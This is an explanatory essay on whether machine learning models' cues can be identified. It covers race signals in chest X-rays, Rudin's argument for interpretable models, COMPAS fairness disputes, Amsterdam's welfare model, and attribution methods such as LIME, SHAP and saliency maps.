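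Weak cues spread across the image would also explain why removing any one part of it made so little difference.

### Shades of grey and the position of the patient

One of the controls had seemed to rule out simple brightness, because Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of 0.50 when they used average pixel values for different tissues. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, used a slightly different measure. For 298,827 X-rays, they recorded only the percentage of each image's pixels that had each shade of grey, which removes all shapes. A model made up of many small decision trees predicted race from these percentages with an AUC of 0.77.

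The two results are compatible because an image that is grey all over can have the same average as one that is half black and half white, even though the percentages of each shade differ. A negative result therefore rules out only the tested version of the cue. Burns and colleagues showed that some of the signal doesn't depend on anatomy that a radiologist could point to. But the shades in an X-ray depend on the machine's settings as well as the patient's body, so the percentages alone don't show where the signal comes from.

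In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report William Lotter's 2024 finding that technical factors, including the position from which the X-ray was taken, contribute a great deal to networks' ability to recognise race. For a standard chest X-ray, the patient stands and the beam enters through the back. When patients are too ill to stand, staff often bring a portable machine to the bed, and the beam enters through the front.

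Gichoya and colleagues had considered differences in imaging, and pointed out that all patients in two of their collections had been through the same process, "presumably independently of race". Lotter's finding casts doubt on that presumption. Even with one machine in one hospital, someone decides how to X-ray each patient, and that decision may depend on how ill the patient is or which department they came through. If hospitals across the country make these decisions in similar ways, the cue will also hold up in external validation.

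Position can't be the whole explanation, though. For X-rays taken from the front or back, it is close to a yes-or-no cue. To produce an AUC of 0.97 on its own, such a cue's frequency would have to differ by 94 percentage points between the groups, for example 97% in one and 3% in the other. Nobody has reported a difference close to that. The model must combine position with other cues, some of which may come from the body.

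The source of the bias is also unclear. If Black patients had X-rays in bed more often, they may have arrived at hospital sicker, or staff may have treated equally sick patients differently. The fault in the images would reflect a different social pattern in each case.

### Encoding race and using it

The discovery caused alarm mainly because networks that can recognise race might be using it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that models underdiagnosed Black patients and women more often, meaning that they wrongly called sick patients healthy. Lotter reports that reducing the influence of the technical factors also reduces this bias.

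To test whether a network trained to diagnose disease also encodes race, researchers often freeze its weights and remove its last layer, which turns internal features into a diagnosis. They then train a new last layer to predict race from the same features. If the new layer can do this, the network encodes race. The test requires access to the network's internal features, so it is not strictly an outside test. Gichoya and colleagues used it and concluded that diagnostic models were at risk of relying on race.

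Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why a network doesn't necessarily use race to detect disease just because race can be recovered from its internal features. Suppose a network converts each X-ray into two numbers and adds them to get a disease score, which is 10 for healthy patients and 20 for sick ones. In one racial group the first number is always 4 higher than the second, and in the other it is always 4 lower. Healthy patients then have 7 and 3, or 3 and 7, and sick patients have 12 and 8, or 8 and 12. A new layer that subtracts the second number from the first will identify race every time. But the disease score doesn't depend on race, because the two numbers add up to the same total in either order.

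A comparison network gives a rough idea of how much encoding to expect without any shortcut. According to Sutariya and Petersen, Glocker's team found that diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs. That network could not have learned a link between race and lung disease, so training on diagnoses seems to have added little to that encoding.

Glocker and colleagues also looked for other reasons for the gaps in diagnosis. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and 33% of their scans showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 41% for White and 42% for Asian patients. When the researchers redrew the test sets to make the groups more alike, the difference in error rates shrank but did not disappear.

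In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly whether diagnoses use patient traits. Foundation models are large networks that engineers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The team took the features that six of these models produced for MIMIC-CXR images, removed everything a linear formula could use to predict a given trait, and trained a new diagnostic layer on what was left. If the diagnoses got worse, they had depended on that trait.

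| Trait | AUC for predicting the trait | Loss in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to detect than race, but removing it caused a loss about 12 times as large. Across 24 traits, the loss depended much more on how closely a trait was associated with the diagnosis than on how strongly the models encoded the trait.

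The small loss for race shows that diagnosis can do without the linear race signal. The original layer may still have used some of it, because the team retrained the diagnostic layer after each removal, which allowed it to find substitutes. The procedure also removed only the linear signal, and a nonlinear model could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91.

Researchers swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays to test whether a model used them, without opening the model. Nobody can run the same test for race, because nobody knows how to change the race signal in an X-ray without changing anything else.

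### Do models that encode race treat groups less equally?

Another approach is to compare models that encode a trait to different degrees. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), Brown and colleagues proposed measuring how fairness varies with the strength of this encoding. If the two are correlated, a shortcut is a plausible reason. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) extended the study of encoding to six diagnostic tasks, using images of the chest, eye and skin. The models' features contained considerable information about age, race and sex, and the researchers argue that this encoding leads to gaps in fairness.

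Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, compared a foundation model with an ordinary diagnostic network. The main disease-related features differed significantly between the sexes or between racial groups in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the ordinary one. Diagnostic layers built on the foundation model also performed less equally across patient groups. By one measure, they were about 11% worse than their own average at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients, even after the test set was adjusted for age and disease rates. But the two networks differed in many other ways, including their training data, and the foundation model performed worse overall.

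Kim and colleagues found no such connection. The gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups averaged 0.069 across nine models, at least 30 times the loss from removing the race signal. Removing race together with the heart conditions associated with it didn't narrow the gap. Instead, the gap followed differences in how common each finding was in each group. Of the six models in the removal test, one of the two that depended most on race had the smallest gap. Six models are too few to conclude much from that ranking, but the failure to narrow the gap is stronger evidence against a connection.

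### Cropping and masking the lungs

If a diagnosis should depend on the lungs, one remedy is to remove the rest of the image. Sutariya and Petersen trained diagnostic networks on MIMIC-CXR images prepared in one of three ways. Masking blacked out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them, cropping cut the image down to a rectangle containing the lungs, and CLAHE enhanced local contrast. They then froze each network, trained a new layer to predict race, and tested the networks and the new layers on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

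| Preparation | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnostic AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Diagnostic AUC, CheXpert | Average diagnostic gap between racial groups, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

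The race figures are far below the 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues reported because these networks were trained to diagnose disease, and only their last layer was trained to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping the images, which lowered the race AUC on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance.

Their table supports a more cautious reading. Cropping did not change the race AUC on MIMIC-CXR, where the race layer had been trained. The lower figure on CheXpert may mean that the networks encoded less about race, or only that the layer's rule worked less well on images from another hospital. The race AUC and the gap between groups also did not change together. Masking lowered the race AUC on CheXpert the most but did not change the gap, while CLAHE narrowed the gap slightly without lowering the race AUC. On MIMIC-CXR, the gap was slightly larger with cropping (0.035)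 than with no preparation (0.033).

### Why no list of controls is complete

After four years of work, it is well established that networks can recognise patients' race from X-rays, and neither body size nor recorded disease alone explains this ability. It is still unclear how much of the signal comes from patients' bodies and how much from the way hospitals take X-rays. The evidence that networks use race to make diagnoses is weak, but no test has ruled out that they do.

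Controlling for more factors would help, but it can't settle the question completely. Suppose researchers match patients on 20 recorded factors and a network still recognises race with an AUC of 0.95. An unrecorded factor might differ between the matched groups and leave traces in the images, and the results would look the same as if the network had found a difference in anatomy. Researchers could then record that factor, but others might remain. Patient position was a factor of this kind until someone examined it. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes the general point that when data have very many variables, many incompatible mechanisms can produce essentially the same observations, so accurate predictions and a coherent story aren't enough to identify the right one.

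The case only partly supports Sullivan's view. Burns and colleagues learned something about the cue from pixel counts, without examining any network's weights. But researchers still can't fully identify the cue, so they don't know which link between the image and the patient to investigate.

A hospital can find out whether a model misses more disease in Black patients by comparing its errors across groups, even without knowing which cue the model uses. Gichoya and colleagues recommend doing this routinely. The comparison requires correct diagnoses, however. Software extracts the disease labels in MIMIC-CXR from radiologists' reports, so if the radiologists overlooked more disease in one group, a model that made the same mistakes would look accurate.

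## Do models simple enough to read remove the problem?

Years of outside tests have not shown researchers which cue a network uses to recognise race in an X-ray. A model whose whole rule fits on an index card needs no such tests, because anyone can read which cues it uses. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks courts, hospitals and lenders should use interpretable models for decisions that can seriously harm people, and that they would usually lose no accuracy. If she is right, the cue question is easy to answer in many of the cases that matter most. The source question remains, as it did for the lender with two districts, even though its entire model was two numbers.

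### Rudin's dilemma

A company that wants to keep its black box can add a second, simpler model that describes what the first one does. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if the description is always right, the company can use it instead of the black box. If the description is right 90% of the time, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody knows which one.

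The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. Doctors rely on blood tests with known error rates, and a rough description of a model might be enough to show that it relies on something absurd. A rough description is much less useful to a defendant who wants to know why his own score is high. The dilemma matters only if a readable model could be just as accurate.

Rudin calls it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get a readable model. She finds that simple models often do about as well as neural networks on tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests. She learned this while predicting failures in New York's power grid. In an August interview, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she recalls that her first black box recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers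 could see what was wrong with the models and the data, and after the corrections the simple models beat the black boxes. The algorithms had differed by at most 1% on the same version of the data, so most of the improvement came from the engineers' corrections.

She has since worked on a mathematical explanation, which she summarises in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025). Many outcomes are partly luck, so of two borrowers with identical application forms, one may repay and the other default. This noise makes models hard to tell apart. Suppose two equally good models disagree about 200 of 1,000 borrowers. Chance alone will typically put their scores about 14 borrowers apart, or 1.4 percentage points, so a lender has no good reason to prefer the one that scores higher. With enough noise, a great many models are about equally good, and some are likely to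 be simple, provided that simple models can come close to what the complex ones compute.

### One curve for each variable

By "simple", Rudin means more than straight-line formulas. In an ordinary logistic regression, each extra year of age has to change the log-odds by the same amount, whether the person is 20 or 80. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

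Here p is the predicted probability, b₀ is a baseline, the x's are inputs such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that the algorithm fits to the data. The algorithm can start with flat curves and go through the variables repeatedly, adding a small step to one curve at a time where that reduces the remaining error. The result is a page of graphs. To make a prediction, a person reads the height of each curve at the patient's value and adds the heights to the baseline.

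In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to records of 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero around 70, and reaches +0.35 at 86. If the baseline is −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and the patient's other curves are all at zero, a 45-year-old has a total of −2.47, or a risk of about 8%, and an 86-year-old has −1.85, or about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds roughly one point, which raises the 86-year-old's total to about −0.85 and the risk to about 30%.

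Adding separate curves can't capture a case where one variable changes the effect of another. In these data, cancer raised the risk most among the youngest patients. Caruana and colleagues therefore added ten terms that each combine two variables, which a reader can view as a coloured map. They compared the AUC of several models on this task and on a larger one, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days:

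| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models match or beat the black boxes, as Rudin would expect, but simple models sometimes do worse. On another pneumonia dataset from the 1990s, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77. An additive model might have closed that gap, but the paper doesn't report a score for one.

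The hospital readmission model is also hard to call readable, because it has more than 4,000 terms. It fails Lipton's test for transparency, since nobody could work through all of it in a reasonable time. A doctor can still look up the few terms that add most to one patient's risk.

### Why asthma seemed to protect people

The pneumonia data came from a mid-1990s project to identify low-risk patients, so that hospitals could treat them at home and keep beds for the others. Neural networks were the most accurate models. The team also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

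AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Rich Caruana, reports that when the team asked about this, the doctors said the pattern was probably real. Asthma is a serious danger for someone with pneumonia, so hospitals had admitted these patients at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send people with asthma home would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive.

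The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same thing, and the team knew several ways to correct it. But they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns like it, for example about pregnant women, that nobody would notice, so they used logistic regression instead.

Two decades later, the asthma pattern appeared again in the additive model's second graph. The model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the earlier study had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, were treated earlier or more aggressively.

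Anyone could see from the model that asthma lowered the score and by how much, which completely answered the cue question. The doctors answered the source question because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. The graph alone cannot show whether a disease is protective or is dangerous but gets better care.

The records in this case were accurate and the pattern was real. The mistake would have been in the analysis, because the target was death after the usual treatment, while the hospital wanted to know the risk without it. Caruana (2022) notes in a talk that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under normal care.

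The doctors' explanation was also a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by checking hospital records to see whether people with asthma reached intensive care more often than equally sick patients without it. Other graphs in the model can also easily be explained in more than one way. For example, the risk jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump might be related to retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact of how the model was fitted.

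Sometimes a graph does reveal a fault in the records. The curve for heart rate had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had entered zero for 91% of patients, apparently because they considered any rate in that range normal.

An expert can easily edit an additive model by flattening or redrawing a curve, but the edit doesn't recover the correct number. Flattening the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as harmless, which the doctors would dispute, and the data contain little about how people with asthma fare without prompt care. Deleting a variable before training can be worse. Matthews (2019), in *Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls*, reports Caruana's advice to leave sensitive attributes such as race in the training data and remove what the model learned from them afterwards. Otherwise, other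 variables can stand in for the deleted one and hide the problem, as place names hid the lender's use of the district.

### A secret score in Florida

A simple model can still be a black box if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS is a risk score that American courts use when deciding on bail and parole. Its developer, Northpointe, calculates the score from 137 questions and does not publish the formula. In 2016 Northpointe gave the news organisation ProPublica the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations.

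ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested again within two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who were rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

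Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, a property called calibration. By that standard, COMPAS does reasonably well, even in ProPublica's figures. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were rearrested.

Both sides can be right about the numbers. Suppose a score has two levels, and in both groups 60% of the people with a high score and 30% of those with a low score are rearrested. The groups differ only in how many people get each score:

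| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 600 people, 360 rearrested | 300 people, 180 rearrested |
| Low score | 400 people, 120 rearrested | 700 people, 210 rearrested |
| Rearrested overall | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |
| High score among those not rearrested | 240 of 520 (46%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| Low score among those rearrested | 120 of 480 (25%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

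The score is perfectly calibrated, yet its errors fall on the two groups much as ProPublica found. This has to happen to some degree whenever the overall rates differ. Let p be the share of a group that is rearrested and v the share of its high scorers who are. Then

F / T = (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − v) / v)

where F is the share of people who are not rearrested but have a high score, and T is the share of rearrested people who have one. If v is the same in both groups but p is not, the right-hand side differs between them, so F and T can't both be equal. The only exception is a score whose high scorers are all rearrested.

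Publishing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, because anyone with the scores and the arrest records can calculate these rates. The two sides disagree about which kind of equality matters. Both also count arrests, so neither calculation shows whether the groups differ in how often they commit crimes.

The data also had a fault. According to *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica kept too many people who were rearrested, which put the two-year rearrest rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting this changes the share of high scorers who were rearrested, but it has little effect on the error rates that made the headlines, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome.

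### Race or age?

Secrecy was a bigger problem in the argument about what the score uses. ProPublica fitted a regression to the scores, controlling for age, sex, previous crimes and later arrests, and reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a medium or high score. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a reply by other researchers, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias.

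Rudin, Wang and Coker raised a more specific objection in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018; journal version 2020). Black defendants in the data were younger than White defendants, with a median age of 27 compared with 33, and young people get higher scores. If a regression doesn't describe the effect of age correctly, part of that effect may appear as an effect of race.

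They tried to work out the true effect of age from the scores alone. Northpointe's documentation gave a formula in which each year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. The lowest score at each age should belong to people with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors. If the documentation was right, these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

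Next they subtracted this age effect and tried to predict what remained of each score from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. Still, adding race explained about 5% of the variation that the method had left unexplained.

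Rudin and colleagues are not quite fair to ProPublica when they write that it assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table divides people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), which don't assume a straight line. But the bands are crude. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall into the same band, although their scores differ by about 0.7 points on the curve that Rudin and colleagues estimated. Age could therefore still explain part of what ProPublica attributed to race.

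Nobody outside the company can check exactly how COMPAS calculates its scores, and three groups of researchers spent years arguing over something the company could have settled by publishing one line. Rudin and colleagues had no data for two sets of questions that go into the score, one on education and work and the other on drug use, and they say their hypotheses about the formula cannot be verified. Jackson and Mendoza, defending COMPAS, answered that the equation in the documentation was only an informal description. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a reply from Rudin's side, asks whether the real equation contains some proprietary transformation of age.

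Rudin also offers an alternative, an algorithm called CORELS that searches for the list of rules that best balances accuracy against length. On the Broward County data, the resulting list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of answers wrong at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

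However, a readable rule can still treat groups unequally. Rudin and colleagues tested an even simpler rule, which predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. It wrongly flagged Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than White ones. Anyone can see that the rule uses age and not race, so people can directly debate whether courts should use age.

### Many good models, many stories

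CORELS returns one list, but other lists may be nearly as accurate. In a 2001 essay, *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, the statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. He gave the example of looking for the best formula that uses five of 30 variables, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Several formulas may predict almost equally well while using different variables, and each suggests a different explanation of the outcome.

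Equally accurate models can rely on different variables, so reading just one can mislead someone who hopes to learn about the world from it. Suppose a lender's records show late rent and late phone bills, and the two agree for 950 of 1,000 borrowers. One readable model might use rent and ignore phone bills, while another does the reverse and is equally accurate. A reporter who saw only the first model might wrongly report that phone bills have nothing to do with default.

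The problem is at least as serious for neural networks. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called it underspecification, meaning that the training data and the usual test don't determine which of many models an engineer ends up with. They trained networks that differed only in their random starting numbers. The networks did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their performance differed under new conditions, such as on retinal photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. So two engineers can train networks the same way, get the same test score and end up with models that rely on different cues.

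Rudin's response is to study all the good models together. Her group has developed methods to list every sparse decision tree within a chosen margin of the best one, and to represent the corresponding set of additive models. She told AIhub that a variable may be important to every good model, to some of them, or to none. For the lender, the full set would show that a good model can leave out rent or the phone bill, but not both. This is more informative than either model alone and helps avoid the newspaper's mistake. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici applied the idea to COMPAS. They considered models that imitate its scores well and looked for the ones that rely on race most and least.

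However, the analyst chooses which kinds of model the set includes and how much accuracy they may lose, and no model in the set can use a variable that nobody recorded. A variable that every good model needs may also stand in for something else, as the lender's district did for income. Rudin seems to accept this, since she recommends investigating causes with methods designed for that purpose rather than inferring them from a predictive model, simple or not.

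### Amsterdam's welfare model

Having many good models also gives people some freedom to choose a fair one, which Rudin counts as an advantage. Amsterdam tried something close to this with Smart Check, a model it built to decide which welfare applications deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in 2025. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, and its 15 inputs did not include nationality or gender.

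City staff could read every curve, but the first version still wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The team then reweighted the training data, which means giving some past cases more influence than others, and the difference largely disappeared in tests. When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and the city abandoned the project.

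A curve shows how much an input adds to the score, but not how common that input is among honest people in each group. Suppose a rule flags everyone who has lived at more than three addresses. If this applies to 30% of honest foreign applicants and 20% of honest Dutch ones in the old files, the rule is biased against foreigners. If the figures among honest new applicants are 15% and 25%, the same rule is biased against the Dutch. Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam, although the reversal alone doesn't prove it. The city discovered the new bias by checking the model's mistakes on real applicants, which it could also have done with a black box.

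### Pictures and language

Most of Rudin's evidence comes from tabular data, and she doesn't claim that it applies unchanged to images or text. She distinguishes noisy problems, such as predicting an arrest, from those where the input determines the answer, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph. In the second kind, randomness hides little of the difference between models, so a more complex model can perform better. She accepts that enormous neural networks dominate image recognition and language.

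Many of the surprising patterns in medical images and photographs of faces fall between these two types. Whether a judge jails a defendant is a noisy outcome, but the input is a photograph, and a short formula can't predict much from pixels. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give an exception, a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Each pixel has one weight, and a map of the weights is easy to read. The weights are negative at the left and right, where the sides of a zero would be. This works because the digits are all in about the same place. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel may be part of a nose in one picture and a wall in the next.

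Rudin also doubts that black boxes have a special ability to find hidden patterns. She argues that if a pattern is important enough to improve predictions, a readable model might find it too. This is plausible for data in a table. For mug shots, somebody would first have had to add a column for how heavy a face looks, and nobody had thought of that feature until Ludwig and Mullainathan's network led people to it. Once the feature has a name, raters can score it and a readable model can use it. Work on mammograms by Rudin's group shows that a feature found in images can be simple to state. She told AIhub that they had discovered a kind of asymmetry between the breasts that can predict cancer years in advance.

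She doesn't object to black boxes where mistakes do little harm, as in advertising, or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines the organs in a scan. She says researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable because they don't yet know what interpretability would mean for such a model.

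## Can explanations of a finished model reveal a cue nobody suspected?

Readable models work well on tables, but the most accurate models for photographs and free text are still large networks. People who depend on such a network can run a separate method on the finished model to explain its behaviour, which is called post hoc explanation. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. These scores would be most useful for finding a cue that nobody suspected, because people can often test a suspected cue by changing the input, as researchers did when they swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

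### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it affects the model's output. The simplest version uses the gradient, ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's score for a class such as "wolf" and x is the brightness of a pixel. The gradient measures how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Suppose the score depends on the amount of fur in the picture, x. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. In a picture with x = 2, a little more or less fur changes nothing, so the gradient is zero, although the fur accounts for the entire score. A method called integrated gradients avoids this. It starts from a baseline x̄, often a black image, gradually turns it into the real image, and averages the gradient along the way:

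E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the fur example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole score.

Other versions are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like the ordinary gradient calculation, but discards negative values on the way.

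### LIME

All these methods need access to the network's weights. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs only the model's outputs. To explain why a model labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME does the following:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
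3. It gets the model's wolf score for every copy.
4. It fits a linear formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible, and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original.

The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. If hiding the snow lowers the score by about 0.3, whatever else is hidden, the snow gets a weight of about 0.3. In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

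Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy of the photograph x, z′ lists the patches visible in z, and πₓ(z) is larger the closer z is to x. The penalty Ω(g) rules out formulas with too many patches.

The result describes the model only near one photograph, and only in terms of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The presence or absence of patches can't explain this, because the sepia tone covers the whole photograph.

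The altered copies are also unlike anything in the training data. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method could then treat those irrelevant parts as evidence of the tumour. They fit a small correction to the model's output scores so that its predictions for partly blacked-out scans match its predictions for complete ones. By their measure, this improved the explanations on brain scans.

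### Shapley values

In game theory, the Shapley value is a way to divide a payout among players who earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) sets out the analogy: each feature is a player, and the prediction is the payout. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used it as the basis of SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. The credit for feature j, out of p features, is

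φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the average prediction when the model gets this person's values for the features in S and other people's values for the rest. The second bracket is how much adding j to S changes that average. The first bracket is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

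Two features can be added in only two orders. Suppose a lender's model gives applicants an average risk of 10%. For one applicant, filling in only her missed rent gives 20%, filling in only her irregular income gives 14%, and filling in both gives 40%. Rent adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 18. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its value is 12. The two values add up to 30 points, the difference between her 40% and the average applicant's 10%.

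Twenty features can form more than a million sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact Shapley values are NP-hard to compute, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always works. SHAP therefore uses approximations, some of which assume that the features are independent. If people who pay their rent late usually pay their phone bills late too, combining one person's rent history with another's phone bills can create combinations that real applicants rarely have. The blacked-out scans had much the same problem.

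### Counterfactual edits

In a counterfactual edit, a researcher changes something in the input and runs the model again. The swapped X-ray markers were edits of this kind, and the morphed mug shots used the same idea. If nothing else changed, a different output is direct evidence that the model uses whatever the researcher changed.

But an edit can miss a cue if another cue has the same effect. The lender's network that read loan descriptions could recognise district B from several local names. Suppose an applicant mentions both the number 14 bus and the cannery, and either is enough to raise her score from 10% to 20%. Deleting either one leaves the score at 20%, so neither seems to matter. Deleting both lowers it to 10%. Shapley values handle this case better. Whichever phrase is added first raises the score by 10 points and the other adds none, so each is credited with the average, five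 points.

### Snow and a photographer's tag

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" when the picture had snow, or a light area at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the predictions were wrong, one for a husky on snow and one for a wolf without snow.

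| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Students who mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but 12 of the students had already thought of snow before seeing them. The students also saw the same photographs both times, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations. The researchers had planted the cue themselves, so the experiment did not uncover one that nobody suspected.

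Another example in the LIME paper comes closer to revealing a cue nobody suspected. A classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. On websites about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of these words was right 69.0% of the time on the websites, though its accuracy on the held-back posts fell to 88.6%.

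Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a cue that nobody had noticed. (Clever Hans was a horse that people around 1900 believed could count.) They examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Their method maps how much each pixel contributed to a model's score by passing the score backwards through the model. For pictures of horses, the maps for a deep neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while those for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

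They confirmed this by editing images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's prediction of "horse" but hardly affected the deep network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

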